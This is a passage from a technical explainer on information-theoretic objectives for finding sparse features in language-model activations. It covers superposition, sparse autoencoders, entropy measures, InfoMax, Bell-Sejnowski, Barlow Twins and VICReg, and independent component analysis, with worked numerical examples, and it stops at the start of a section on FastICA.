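# InfoMax, independent component analysis and rate objectives for finding sparse features in neural network activations

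## Activations, features and measures of information

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes, and much of it splits the network's internal state into parts that a person can understand. For language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few parts out of many thousands. An older family of methods uses information theory for the same task. Its objectives include keeping as much information about the input as possible (InfoMax), making the parts statistically independent (independent component analysis, ICA), and limiting the number of bits in the description (rate terms).

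### Neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector $x$, called the activation, for each token. Its dimension $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. When a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, researchers call the coordinates neurons.

Some neurons respond almost entirely to one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Its activity alone therefore doesn't identify which of the four is present.

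Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out the best-known explanation. They take a feature to be, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents (they discuss three definitions and do not insist on any), and they suppose that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Up to a constant offset, the activation is then a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i w_i$$

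Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the source $s_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the additivity with an example from an image network, where the representation of an elephant plus the representation of a pink ball is close to the representation of one picture that contains both.

Superposition is the case in which $n$ exceeds $d$. A $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. When a feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears faintly present. This interference is rare if features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to fit five synthetic features into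 two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example of how features can be read out. Two features are each on (1) or off (0), independently, with probability $p$ of being on, and the network stores them in a single number, $x = s_1 - s_2$. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This readout is wrong only when both features are on, because they then cancel. It explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$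 of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each have their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and rotating back restores the original code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemanticity can also be a by-product of sparse regularisation or noise. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires for only one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it fires for two, so training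 favours the polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of many directions, a large sample of activations may be enough to find the directions. An SAE is an attempt to do this. It has $m$ units, usually many more than $d$ (such a code is overcomplete), and consists of an encoder that computes the code $z$ and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from it:

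$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one direction per unit, form the dictionary. Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most units to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs this way, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 units. One of their units responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate it. No single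 neuron in the model responds to Arabic script in a similar way.

A more direct penalty would count the active units, a quantity written $\lVert z \rVert_0$ and called L0, but a count has no useful gradient for training. L1 does, but it makes the unit values too small, a bias called shrinkage. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times one dictionary direction of length 1. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the trained unit's value is 0.8 instead of the correct 1. Halving every $z_i$ and doubling every dictionary direction also halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so practitioners usually fix the directions at length 1.

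Two later variants avoid shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a top-k encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty from the loss and lets the researcher choose the number of active units directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each unit a threshold $\theta > 0$. Values above $\theta$ pass through unchanged and all others become zero. Their loss penalises L0 directly. For any single input this loss is flat in $\theta$ almost everywhere, but its average over inputs is not. They estimate the slope of that average from the inputs that give values close to the threshold.

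SAEs are still widely used. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies top-k SAEs to reasoning models, choosing them to avoid shrinkage. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's open SAE collection Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAE variants differ more in how well they reconstruct activations than in how interpretable their units are. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as top-k SAEs with the same number of active units, but human and automated raters found randomly chosen units from each about equally interpretable.

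### Entropy and related measures

Two units, $A$ and $B$, are enough to illustrate most of the definitions. Each is recorded only as on (1) or off (0). Suppose both are on for 3/8 of tokens, both are off for 3/8, and each is on alone for 1/8. Each unit is then on for half of the tokens, far more often than a typical SAE unit, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

**Entropy**, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made the basis of the field, measures the uncertainty about a discrete variable in bits:

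$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy of $X$ is also the smallest average number of bits per value needed to encode a long sequence of values of $X$. Here $H(A) = H(B) = 1$ bit. A variable that marks a rare event has little entropy. For example, a marker for Arabic script that is on for 0.13% of tokens has about 0.014 bits. Applying the same formula to the four joint outcomes gives the joint entropy, $H(A,B) \approx 1.811$ bits.

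**Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from $p$ with a code built for $q$. If $p$ is the joint distribution of $A$ and $B$, and $q$ gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4, the divergence is 0.189 bits. The divergence in the other direction, $D(q \,\|\, p)$, is 0.208 bits. Because it depends on direction, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

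**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

For the two units this is $1 + 1 - 1.811 = 0.189$ bits. It matches the previous figure because mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one $A$ and $B$ would have if they kept their individual rates but were independent. In that independent distribution, all four outcomes have probability 1/4.

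**Total correlation** extends the idea to any number of units:

$$TC(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(z_i) - H(z_1, \dots, z_m)$$

Total correlation is zero exactly when all the units are independent, and for two units it equals their mutual information. Adding a third unit, $C$, that is an exact copy of $A$ brings the sum of the separate entropies to 3 bits but leaves the joint entropy at 1.811 bits, so total correlation rises by one bit, from 0.189 to 1.189 bits.

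**Differential entropy** is the counterpart of entropy for a continuous variable with density $p$:

$$h(X) = -\int p(x) \log_2 p(x)\, dx$$

Differential entropy depends on the scale of the variable. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. Multiplying it by 8 raises this to 3 bits, and halving it instead gives −1 bit. In general $h(cX) = h(X) + \log_2 |c|$, and for an invertible matrix $W$ the added term is $\log_2 |\det W|$. Ellerman (2020), in *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*, quotes Shannon's remark that the continuous measure is "relative to the coordinate system". An objective that only maximises the differential entropy of a code has no maximum, because larger weights always raise it. Rescaling does not change the mutual information between continuous variables, because rescaling $X$ adds the same term to $h(X)$ and to $h(X,Y)$,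 and the two cancel. Total correlation is also unchanged, for the same reason, as long as each unit gets its own scale factor.

**Covariance** is a cruder measure of dependence, and much cheaper to estimate:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E\big[(X - E[X])(Y - E[Y])\big]$$

The covariance of $A$ and $B$ is $3/8 - 1/4 = 1/8$. Both standard deviations are 1/2, so dividing the covariance by their product gives a correlation of 0.5. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ contains the covariances of all pairs of coordinates, with the variances on its diagonal.

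**Whitening** is a linear transformation $\tilde{x} = V(x - \mu)$, where $V$ satisfies $V \Sigma V^\top = I$. The result has zero mean, unit variances and no correlations. One valid choice is $V = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. Any rotation of whitened data is also white, so whitening alone does not determine a unique set of directions. For the two units, recoding on and off as $a, b = \pm 1$ gives each unit mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5. Then $u_1 = (a + b)/\sqrt{3}$ and $u_2 = a - b$ are white.

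However, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are far from independent. Exactly one of them is always zero, $u_2$ when the two original units agree and $u_1$ when they disagree. The mutual information between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is 0.811 bits, more than four times that between the original units, so removing the correlation has made the dependence stronger.

### Units with different meanings

Interpretability researchers want an SAE's units to be semantically distinct, meaning that each unit responds to one concept that a person can state, and different units respond to different concepts. The standard loss does not measure this. If a dictionary contains the same direction twice, an activation of size $a$ along that direction incurs an L1 penalty of $a$ whether one unit represents all of it or the two copies split it. A top-k or L0 constraint discourages both copies from firing on the same input, but each can fire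 on different inputs without increasing the loss.

The loss can even be lower when one unit mixes two concepts. Suppose the concepts have perpendicular directions and appear together, each with strength 1. Two separate units incur an L1 penalty of 2, while one unit pointing halfway between them has a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the same reconstruction. Shi and colleagues describe the same incentive in terms of the number of active units, since representing a conjunction with a single unit takes fewer than using one for each part. Gao and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each point its own unit, but would reveal no structure.

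Trained SAEs show some of these faults. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, distinguish two requirements that discussions of SAEs often conflate: each unit should have a single meaning, and no two units should be redundant, that is, have nearly the same dictionary direction. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found that the units which account for the largest share of total activation are systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, a pattern hidden by averaging over all units. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, also found that the dictionary directions of published SAEs often overlap more than the number of units and dimensions would require.

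An information-theoretic objective might supply what the standard loss lacks. In the example above, the duplicate unit added nothing to the L1 penalty but added a full bit of total correlation. However, total correlation depends only on probabilities, and two concepts with different meanings can still constantly occur together. In an early attempt to use information to compare SAEs, Bricken and colleagues hoped that the best SAE would be the one that minimised the total information of the autoencoder and the data. But this measure did not generally track how interpretable the units looked, and SAEs with hundreds of active units per input could score better than much sparser ones.

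## Information maximisation

Redundancy reduction, an idea from neuroscience, is a precursor of InfoMax. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, suggested that relays in the sensory pathways recode their inputs to remove redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Barlow treated nerve fibres as noiseless and binary, with each fibre either carrying an impulse or not in each short interval. Reducing redundancy then means using fewer impulses to carry the same messages, by assigning the output with no impulses to the most common input and outputs with more impulses to rarer inputs.

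Barlow illustrated the rule with two input fibres and two output fibres, for which there are 24 reversible codes. The same rule can recode the units $A$ and $B$ from the earlier example into two new units, $X$ and $Y$:

| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both off | 3/8 | both off |
| both on | 3/8 | $X$ only |
| $A$ only | 1/8 | $Y$ only |
| $B$ only | 1/8 | both on |

The average number of active units falls from 1 to 0.75. The joint entropy stays at 1.811 bits because the code is reversible. With these probabilities $X$ and $Y$ are also independent, since $X$ is on half of the time, $Y$ a quarter of the time, and both 1/8 of the time. Total correlation therefore falls from 0.189 bits to zero. But $Y$ is on exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ. Barlow pointed out the same effect in a similar case, where the output fibre signals a relation between the inputs and the response to either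 input alone does not explain it. If $A$ and $B$ each stood for a concept, the independent code would replace one of them with a unit for "exactly one of the two".

Barlow's later paper *Redundancy reduction revisited* argues that the original hypothesis put too much weight on compression but was right about the importance of redundancy.

### Linsker's principle

Linsker, in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1988), proposed that each layer of a network should preserve as much information as possible about its input. Given the distribution of the input $x$, the noise and a set of allowed maps, InfoMax selects the map whose output $y$ has the largest mutual information with $x$:

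$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

The first term is large when the outputs are varied. The second term is the entropy that remains in $y$ once $x$ is known, and it is small when noise rarely causes the same input to produce different outputs.

Without noise, all invertible maps satisfy this principle equally well. If $x$ is discrete and the map is one-to-one, $H(y \mid x) = 0$ and $H(y) = H(x)$. All 24 of Barlow's reversible codes therefore preserve the same 1.811 bits, including the one that leaves $A$ and $B$ unchanged. For continuous variables, the mutual information is infinite for every invertible map, so a matrix that separates features perfectly scores no higher than one that mixes them.

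Noise makes the information finite, but the weights must also be constrained, because larger weights strengthen the signal relative to the noise and the information grows without limit. In *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, Linsker first required the squared weights of each unit to sum to 1. Linsker called this constraint "quite arbitrary" and showed that it is unnecessary if each input line to a unit has its own noise, because larger weights then amplify the noise too.

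The linear Gaussian case has an exact formula. Let $y = Wx + n$, where $x$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and the noise $n$ is Gaussian, independent of $x$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $m$ units. A Gaussian vector with covariance $C$ has differential entropy $\tfrac12 \log_2\big((2\pi e)^m \det C\big)$. The output has covariance $W\Sigma W^\top + \sigma^2 I$, and once $x$ is known only the noise remains uncertain, with covariance $\sigma^2 I$. Subtracting the two entropies cancels the constants:

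$$I(x;y) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{W\Sigma W^\top}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For two units whose signals have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, with noise variance 0.1, the determinant is $11^2 - (10\rho)^2$. The information is $\tfrac12\log_2 121 \approx 3.46$ bits at $\rho = 0$ and $\tfrac12\log_2 40 \approx 2.66$ bits at $\rho = 0.9$. The correlation reduces the information by 0.8 bits because the second unit's signal is mostly redundant with the first's.

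### When redundancy helps

As long as the signal variances are fixed, uncorrelated units carry more information at every noise level. With noise variance 10, for example, the two figures are 0.138 and 0.133 bits. The preference can reverse if the constraint is on the weights instead. Suppose the input has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 2 and 1, and each unit's squared weights sum to 1. The units can read one coordinate each, or both can read the stronger one:

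| Noise variance | One coordinate each | Both on the stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.93 bits | 2.68 bits |
| 10 | 0.200 bits | 0.243 bits |

When noise is high, $\log\det(I + M)$ is close to the trace of $M$, so information depends almost entirely on the total signal variance and very little on whether the units overlap. In this case, two readings of the same strong signal are useful because averaging them halves the noise variance.

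The best compromise has a formula that engineers call water-filling. If the input has variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, the total squared weight that the units should place on that direction is

$$p_k = \max\!\left(\nu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_k},\; 0\right)$$

where the level $\nu$ makes the $p_k$ add up to the total allowed. In the example, the weaker coordinate gets no weight at all once the noise variance reaches 4. Linsker found a gradual version of this in simulations of units with local connections. As the noise rose, neighbouring units drew on increasingly overlapping sets of inputs. Doi, in *Diversity of efficient coding solutions for a population of noisy linear neurons*, likewise found that noisier neurons make the optimal code more redundant.

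The encoder of an SAE adds no noise, so a researcher who applies the Gaussian formula to it has to choose $\sigma^2$. That choice affects whether the best code has distinct or duplicate units. It also affects which directions the code keeps, because water-filling drops low-variance directions first, regardless of what they represent, and a rare concept can easily have low variance.

### The Bell-Sejnowski objective

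Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution*, considered the limit of zero noise and used a bounded output function to keep the problem finite. Let $u = Wx$ and $y_i = g(u_i)$, with as many units as input dimensions and $W$ invertible. The function $g$ increases smoothly from 0 to 1, such as the logistic function $g(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the output has a little noise whose distribution does not depend on $W$, then $h(y \mid x)$ is constant, so maximising information is equivalent to maximising $h(y)$.

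The change-of-variables rule for densities gives $p(y) = p(x)/|\det J|$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to $x$. Its entries are $g'(u_i)W_{ij}$, so $|\det J| = |\det W| \prod_i g'(u_i)$. Taking the average of $-\log p(y)$ gives

$$h(y) = h(x) + \log|\det W| + \sum_{i} E\big[\log g'(u_i)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $W$. The second grows with the weights and falls to minus infinity when two rows of $W$ become parallel, so it keeps the units from copying each other. The third counteracts large weights, because they push $u_i$ into the flat ends of $g$, where the slope is close to zero. With natural logarithms, the gradient is

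$$\frac{\partial h(y)}{\partial W} = (W^\top)^{-1} + E\big[\varphi(u)\,x^\top\big], \qquad \varphi(u_i) = \frac{g''(u_i)}{g'(u_i)}$$

and for the logistic function $\varphi(u_i) = 1 - 2y_i$. Setting the gradient to zero and multiplying by $W^\top$ on the right gives $E[\varphi(u_i)u_j] = 0$ for every pair of different units. When $\varphi$ is curved, this condition involves higher moments of the data as well as correlations.

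The definition of total correlation splits the same objective in another way:

$$h(y) = \sum_{i} h(y_i) - TC(y)$$

Because $g$ is invertible and acts on each unit separately, $TC(y) = TC(u)$. Bell and Sejnowski (1994) write in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation* that the algorithm maximises the individual entropies and "incidentally" minimises the mutual information between outputs. A variable confined to values between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of at most zero, so $h(y)$ is also at most zero, and it reaches zero only if the outputs are uniform and independent.

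If the activations are an invertible mixture of independent sources, and $g$ is the cumulative distribution function of each source, unmixing them maximises the output entropy. If $g$ does not match the source distributions, the best $W$ may leave the outputs somewhat dependent because this makes each one more uniform. Choosing $g$ therefore amounts to assuming a distribution for the sources, which is why the objective is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

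If $g$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, then $\varphi(u) = -u$, and for zero-mean data the condition for a maximum reduces to $E[uu^\top] = I$. Every whitening matrix satisfies this condition, whether or not the resulting units are independent.

### Variance and decorrelation penalties

The Bell-Sejnowski formula needs a square $W$, while SAEs are usually overcomplete. A common substitute works with the covariance matrix $C$ of the units' values $z$. If those values are Gaussian, their entropy is $\tfrac12\log\det C$ plus a constant. Write $C = DRD$, where $D$ is diagonal and contains the standard deviations, and $R$ is the correlation matrix. Then

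$$\log\det C = \sum_{i} \log \mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \log\det R$$

For Gaussian units, $-\tfrac12\log\det R$ is exactly the total correlation, so this is again a sum of separate entropies minus total correlation. Now let $R = I + E$, where $E$ contains the correlations and has zeros on its diagonal. With natural logarithms,

$$\log\det(I + E) = \mathrm{tr}\,E - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,E^2 + \tfrac13\,\mathrm{tr}\,E^3 - \dots \approx -\tfrac12\,\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2$$

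because the trace of $E$ is zero. The squared norm on the right is the sum of all squared correlations, counting each pair twice. Maximising the entropy thus becomes a reward for variance plus a penalty on squared correlations. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, uses these two terms in a sparse autoencoder with no decoder.

The approximation is good only for small correlations. *Explicit Mutual Information Maximization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) rescales the matrices in its loss for this reason, since a low-order expansion of the log-determinant is more accurate when the eigenvalues are close to 1. For two units with correlation $\rho$, the exact value is $\ln(1-\rho^2)$ and the approximation is $-\rho^2$:

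| $\rho$ | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | −0.288 | −0.250 |
| 0.9 | −1.661 | −0.810 |
| 1 | −∞ | −1 |

The exact term rules out duplicate units, but the approximation adds only a finite penalty for them, which a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss can outweigh.

Both versions assume the units are Gaussian. The Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so for other distributions the log-determinant gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and raising the bound may not raise the entropy. SAE units are zero on most inputs and are far from Gaussian. Linear units also cause a problem when the code is overcomplete ($m > d$). Their correlation matrix has rank at most $d$, so its determinant is zero and the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries is at least $m^2/d - m$. A nonlinearity such as ReLU can remove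 this limit on the rank.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

These penalties became popular in self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. A typical method makes two distorted copies of an image, for example by cropping and changing colours, and trains a network to give both copies similar output vectors, called embeddings. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, a failure called collapse. Rewarding information in the embeddings is one way to prevent this.

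Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, named their method after Barlow. It minimises

$$L = \sum_i (1 - K_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} K_{ij}^2$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of images, between unit $i$ for one copy and unit $j$ for the other. The loss has no variance term because the correlations already normalise each unit. Once the two copies have nearly the same embedding, $K$ is close to the ordinary correlation matrix $R$, and the second sum becomes the decorrelation penalty. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) uses this step to derive a loss of nearly the same form from mutual information. *Self-Supervised Learning via Maximum Entropy Coding* (2022) obtains the Barlow Twins loss as a second-order expansion of a coding-rate objective.

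Zbontar and colleagues tested each term by training a linear classifier on the network's representation of ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 71.4% with both terms, 57.3% without the decorrelation term, and 0.1% with the decorrelation term alone, which is no better than guessing. Decorrelation was useful only alongside the other term, which determined what the units should represent.

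Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, separated the terms more explicitly. For embeddings $z$ and $z'$ of the two copies, the loss adds

$$\begin{aligned} s &= E\,\lVert z - z' \rVert_2^2 \\ v(z) &= \frac1m \sum_i \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \epsilon}\,\big) \\ c(z) &= \frac1m \sum_{i\neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)^2 \end{aligned}$$

and applies $v$ and $c$ to each copy's embeddings separately. Their main experiments used weights of 25 for $s$ and $v$ and 1 for $c$. Unlike a log-variance term, $v$ stops pushing once a unit's standard deviation reaches about 1. Bardes and colleagues used the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance itself vanishes near collapse. After longer training than in the ablations, both VICReg and Barlow Twins reached 73.2% on the same kind of test. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised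 Representations* (2022) proves that the two losses have the same minima if the embeddings must be exactly white.

The Gaussian derivation requires noise, and these networks have none, so the link to information theory is looser than it appears from the formulas. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) call the usual assumption of a stochastic network unrealistic. They instead relate VICReg to mutual information for deterministic networks, under explicitly stated assumptions.

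### Rotations that the penalties cannot detect

Rotating a white code leaves it white, since $QIQ^\top = I$ for any rotation $Q$. Any objective that depends only on the covariance matrix therefore gives the original and rotated codes the same value, whether it uses the full log-determinant or the penalties that approximate it.

The two codes can still be very different. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

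$$v_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables in both pairs have unit variance and are uncorrelated. But in every sample, exactly one of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is zero. Each has an entropy of 1.5 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their total correlation is 1 bit, compared with zero for the original pair. Each source now affects both units, as in the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation that makes two neurons polysemantic.

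A linear map from 512 dimensions to 512 units has 262,144 weights. Whitening imposes 131,328 conditions on them and leaves 130,816 rotation angles free. Linsker's Gaussian model has a similar ambiguity because its optimum determines how strongly the units respond to each spatial frequency but not the phases, so differently shaped sets of weights preserve equal amounts of information. Linsker resolved this by assuming that long connections are noisier than short ones, which suits brains but has no obvious counterpart for directions in activation space.

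VICReg has the same problem. If the embeddings are white, rotating both leaves its loss unchanged, because the distance between them and their covariances stay the same. Rotation also leaves the Barlow Twins loss unchanged at its optimum, where $K = I$. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) adds a term for the distribution of the embeddings' lengths, but rotation does not change lengths either. The accuracy tests cannot detect the problem, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation.

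Bardes and colleagues aimed to reduce other dependencies in the representation as well as correlations, by computing the loss on the outputs of an expander, a small nonlinear network on top of the representation. This can work in principle because two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one is uncorrelated with every bounded function of the other. But the first layer of a freely trained expander can undo any rotation of the representation, so the loss still does not favour one set of axes of the representation. Pairwise independence could also leave dependencies among three or more units, which *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) studies by extending Barlow Twins.

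A term that depends on more than covariances can distinguish between rotations of a code. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders Using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) combines a VICReg-style variance penalty with reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. The variance penalty stops the code from shrinking towards zero, so the dictionary directions do not need a fixed length. With linear decoders, this produced features and reconstructions comparable to those of the standard method on handwritten digits and patches of photographs. The L1 penalty distinguishes between rotations. For example, rotating the code $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees preserves its length but raises its L1 norm from 1 to about 1.41.

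## Independent component analysis and its link to sparse autoencoders

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that covariances cannot determine, and it does so by assuming a model of how the data arose. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the model with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In general,

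$$x = As$$

where the $d$ sources in $s$ are independent and have mean zero, and the $d \times d$ mixing matrix $A$ is invertible. Both $A$ and $s$ are unknown. For activations, column $a_i$ of $A$ is the direction of feature $i$. This is the weighted sum of feature directions from the start, but with exactly as many features as dimensions, so the model has no room for superposition. ICA estimates the inverse $W = A^{-1}$, whose rows $w_i$ give the units $u_i = w_i^\top x$.

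The model does not determine the order, scale or sign of the sources. Doubling $s_i$ and halving $a_i$ gives the same data, and so does flipping the sign of both. By convention each source has variance 1, which leaves only the order and the signs undetermined.

A unit generally reads from one direction and writes to another. Suppose two units write to $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then the first unit reads from $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which is perpendicular to $a_2$, so the second source has no effect on it. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which applies ICA to language models, therefore keeps a "reading map" for measuring components and a "writing map" for changing activations. The encoder and decoder of an SAE have the same two roles.

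### Why the sources must not be Gaussian

Whitening solves part of the problem. If $\tilde{x} = Vx$ is white, then $\tilde{x} = \tilde{A}s$ with $\tilde{A} = VA$, and because the sources are uncorrelated with variance 1,

$$I = E[\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top] = \tilde{A}\,E[ss^\top]\,\tilde{A}^\top = \tilde{A}\tilde{A}^\top$$

The remaining mixing matrix is therefore a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

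If the sources are Gaussian, no method can find that rotation. The joint density of $d$ independent standard Gaussians is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert s \rVert^2/2)$, which depends only on the length of $s$. Rotating the sources therefore gives data with exactly the same distribution, so no statistic of any order can distinguish the rotated sources from the originals. ICA still works with one Gaussian source, because the other sources determine its direction. With several, it can still find the non-Gaussian directions, but the axes it returns within the subspace spanned by the Gaussian sources are arbitrary. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) describes the assumption of non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference between ICA and classical multivariate statistics.

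Non-Gaussian sources leave a trace because mixing tends to make variables more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests. A simple measure of this is the excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero is

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = E[y^4] - 3\,(E[y^2])^2$$

Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian. Supergaussian variables have positive kurtosis, with a sharp peak and heavy tails, while subgaussian variables have negative kurtosis and are usually flatter or have two peaks. Kurtosis is additive for independent variables, and $\mathrm{kurt}(cy) = c^4\,\mathrm{kurt}(y)$.

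Take two independent sources with the Laplace density $p(s) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}e^{-\sqrt2|s|}$, which has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 3. Mixing them at 45 degrees gives $y = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$, which also has variance 1, and

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac14 \cdot 3 = 1.5$$

At 22.5 degrees the kurtosis is 2.25, and an equal mixture of 100 such sources has a kurtosis of 0.03. The white projection with the largest kurtosis is therefore one of the two sources. For the earlier pair of $\pm1$ sources, the kurtosis is $-2$ before the 45-degree rotation and $-1$ after it. The unmixed variables again have kurtosis further from zero, so kurtosis distinguishes two codes that score the same under the decorrelation penalties.

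Rare features are extremely non-Gaussian. A feature that is on with probability $p$ and off otherwise has, after scaling to variance 1, an excess kurtosis of $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$. The Arabic script feature is on for 0.13% of tokens, so its excess kurtosis is about 764. Kurtosis alone can miss a source, because the excess kurtosis of an on-off feature is zero when $p$ is about 21%, even though the feature is not Gaussian.

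Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers. Among 1,000 samples, a single value ten standard deviations from the mean adds about 10 to the average fourth power, more than three times the excess kurtosis of a Laplace variable.

Negentropy is a better-founded measure. It is the gap between the differential entropy of a Gaussian and that of $y$, when both have the same variance:

$$J(y) = h(y_{\text{Gauss}}) - h(y)$$

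It is zero only if $y$ is Gaussian. Rotating a white code changes neither its joint entropy nor the variances of its units, so the definition of total correlation gives

$$TC(u) = \text{constant} - \sum_i J(u_i)$$

So among white codes, making the units as non-Gaussian as possible is the same as minimising their total correlation. In the Laplace example, each source has a negentropy of 0.104 bits and each 45-degree mixture has 0.035 bits. The total correlation of the two mixtures is twice the difference, about 0.14 bits.

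### FastICA

Computing negentropy requires the density of every candidate projection. FastICA, the standard ICA algorithm, uses an approximation instead:

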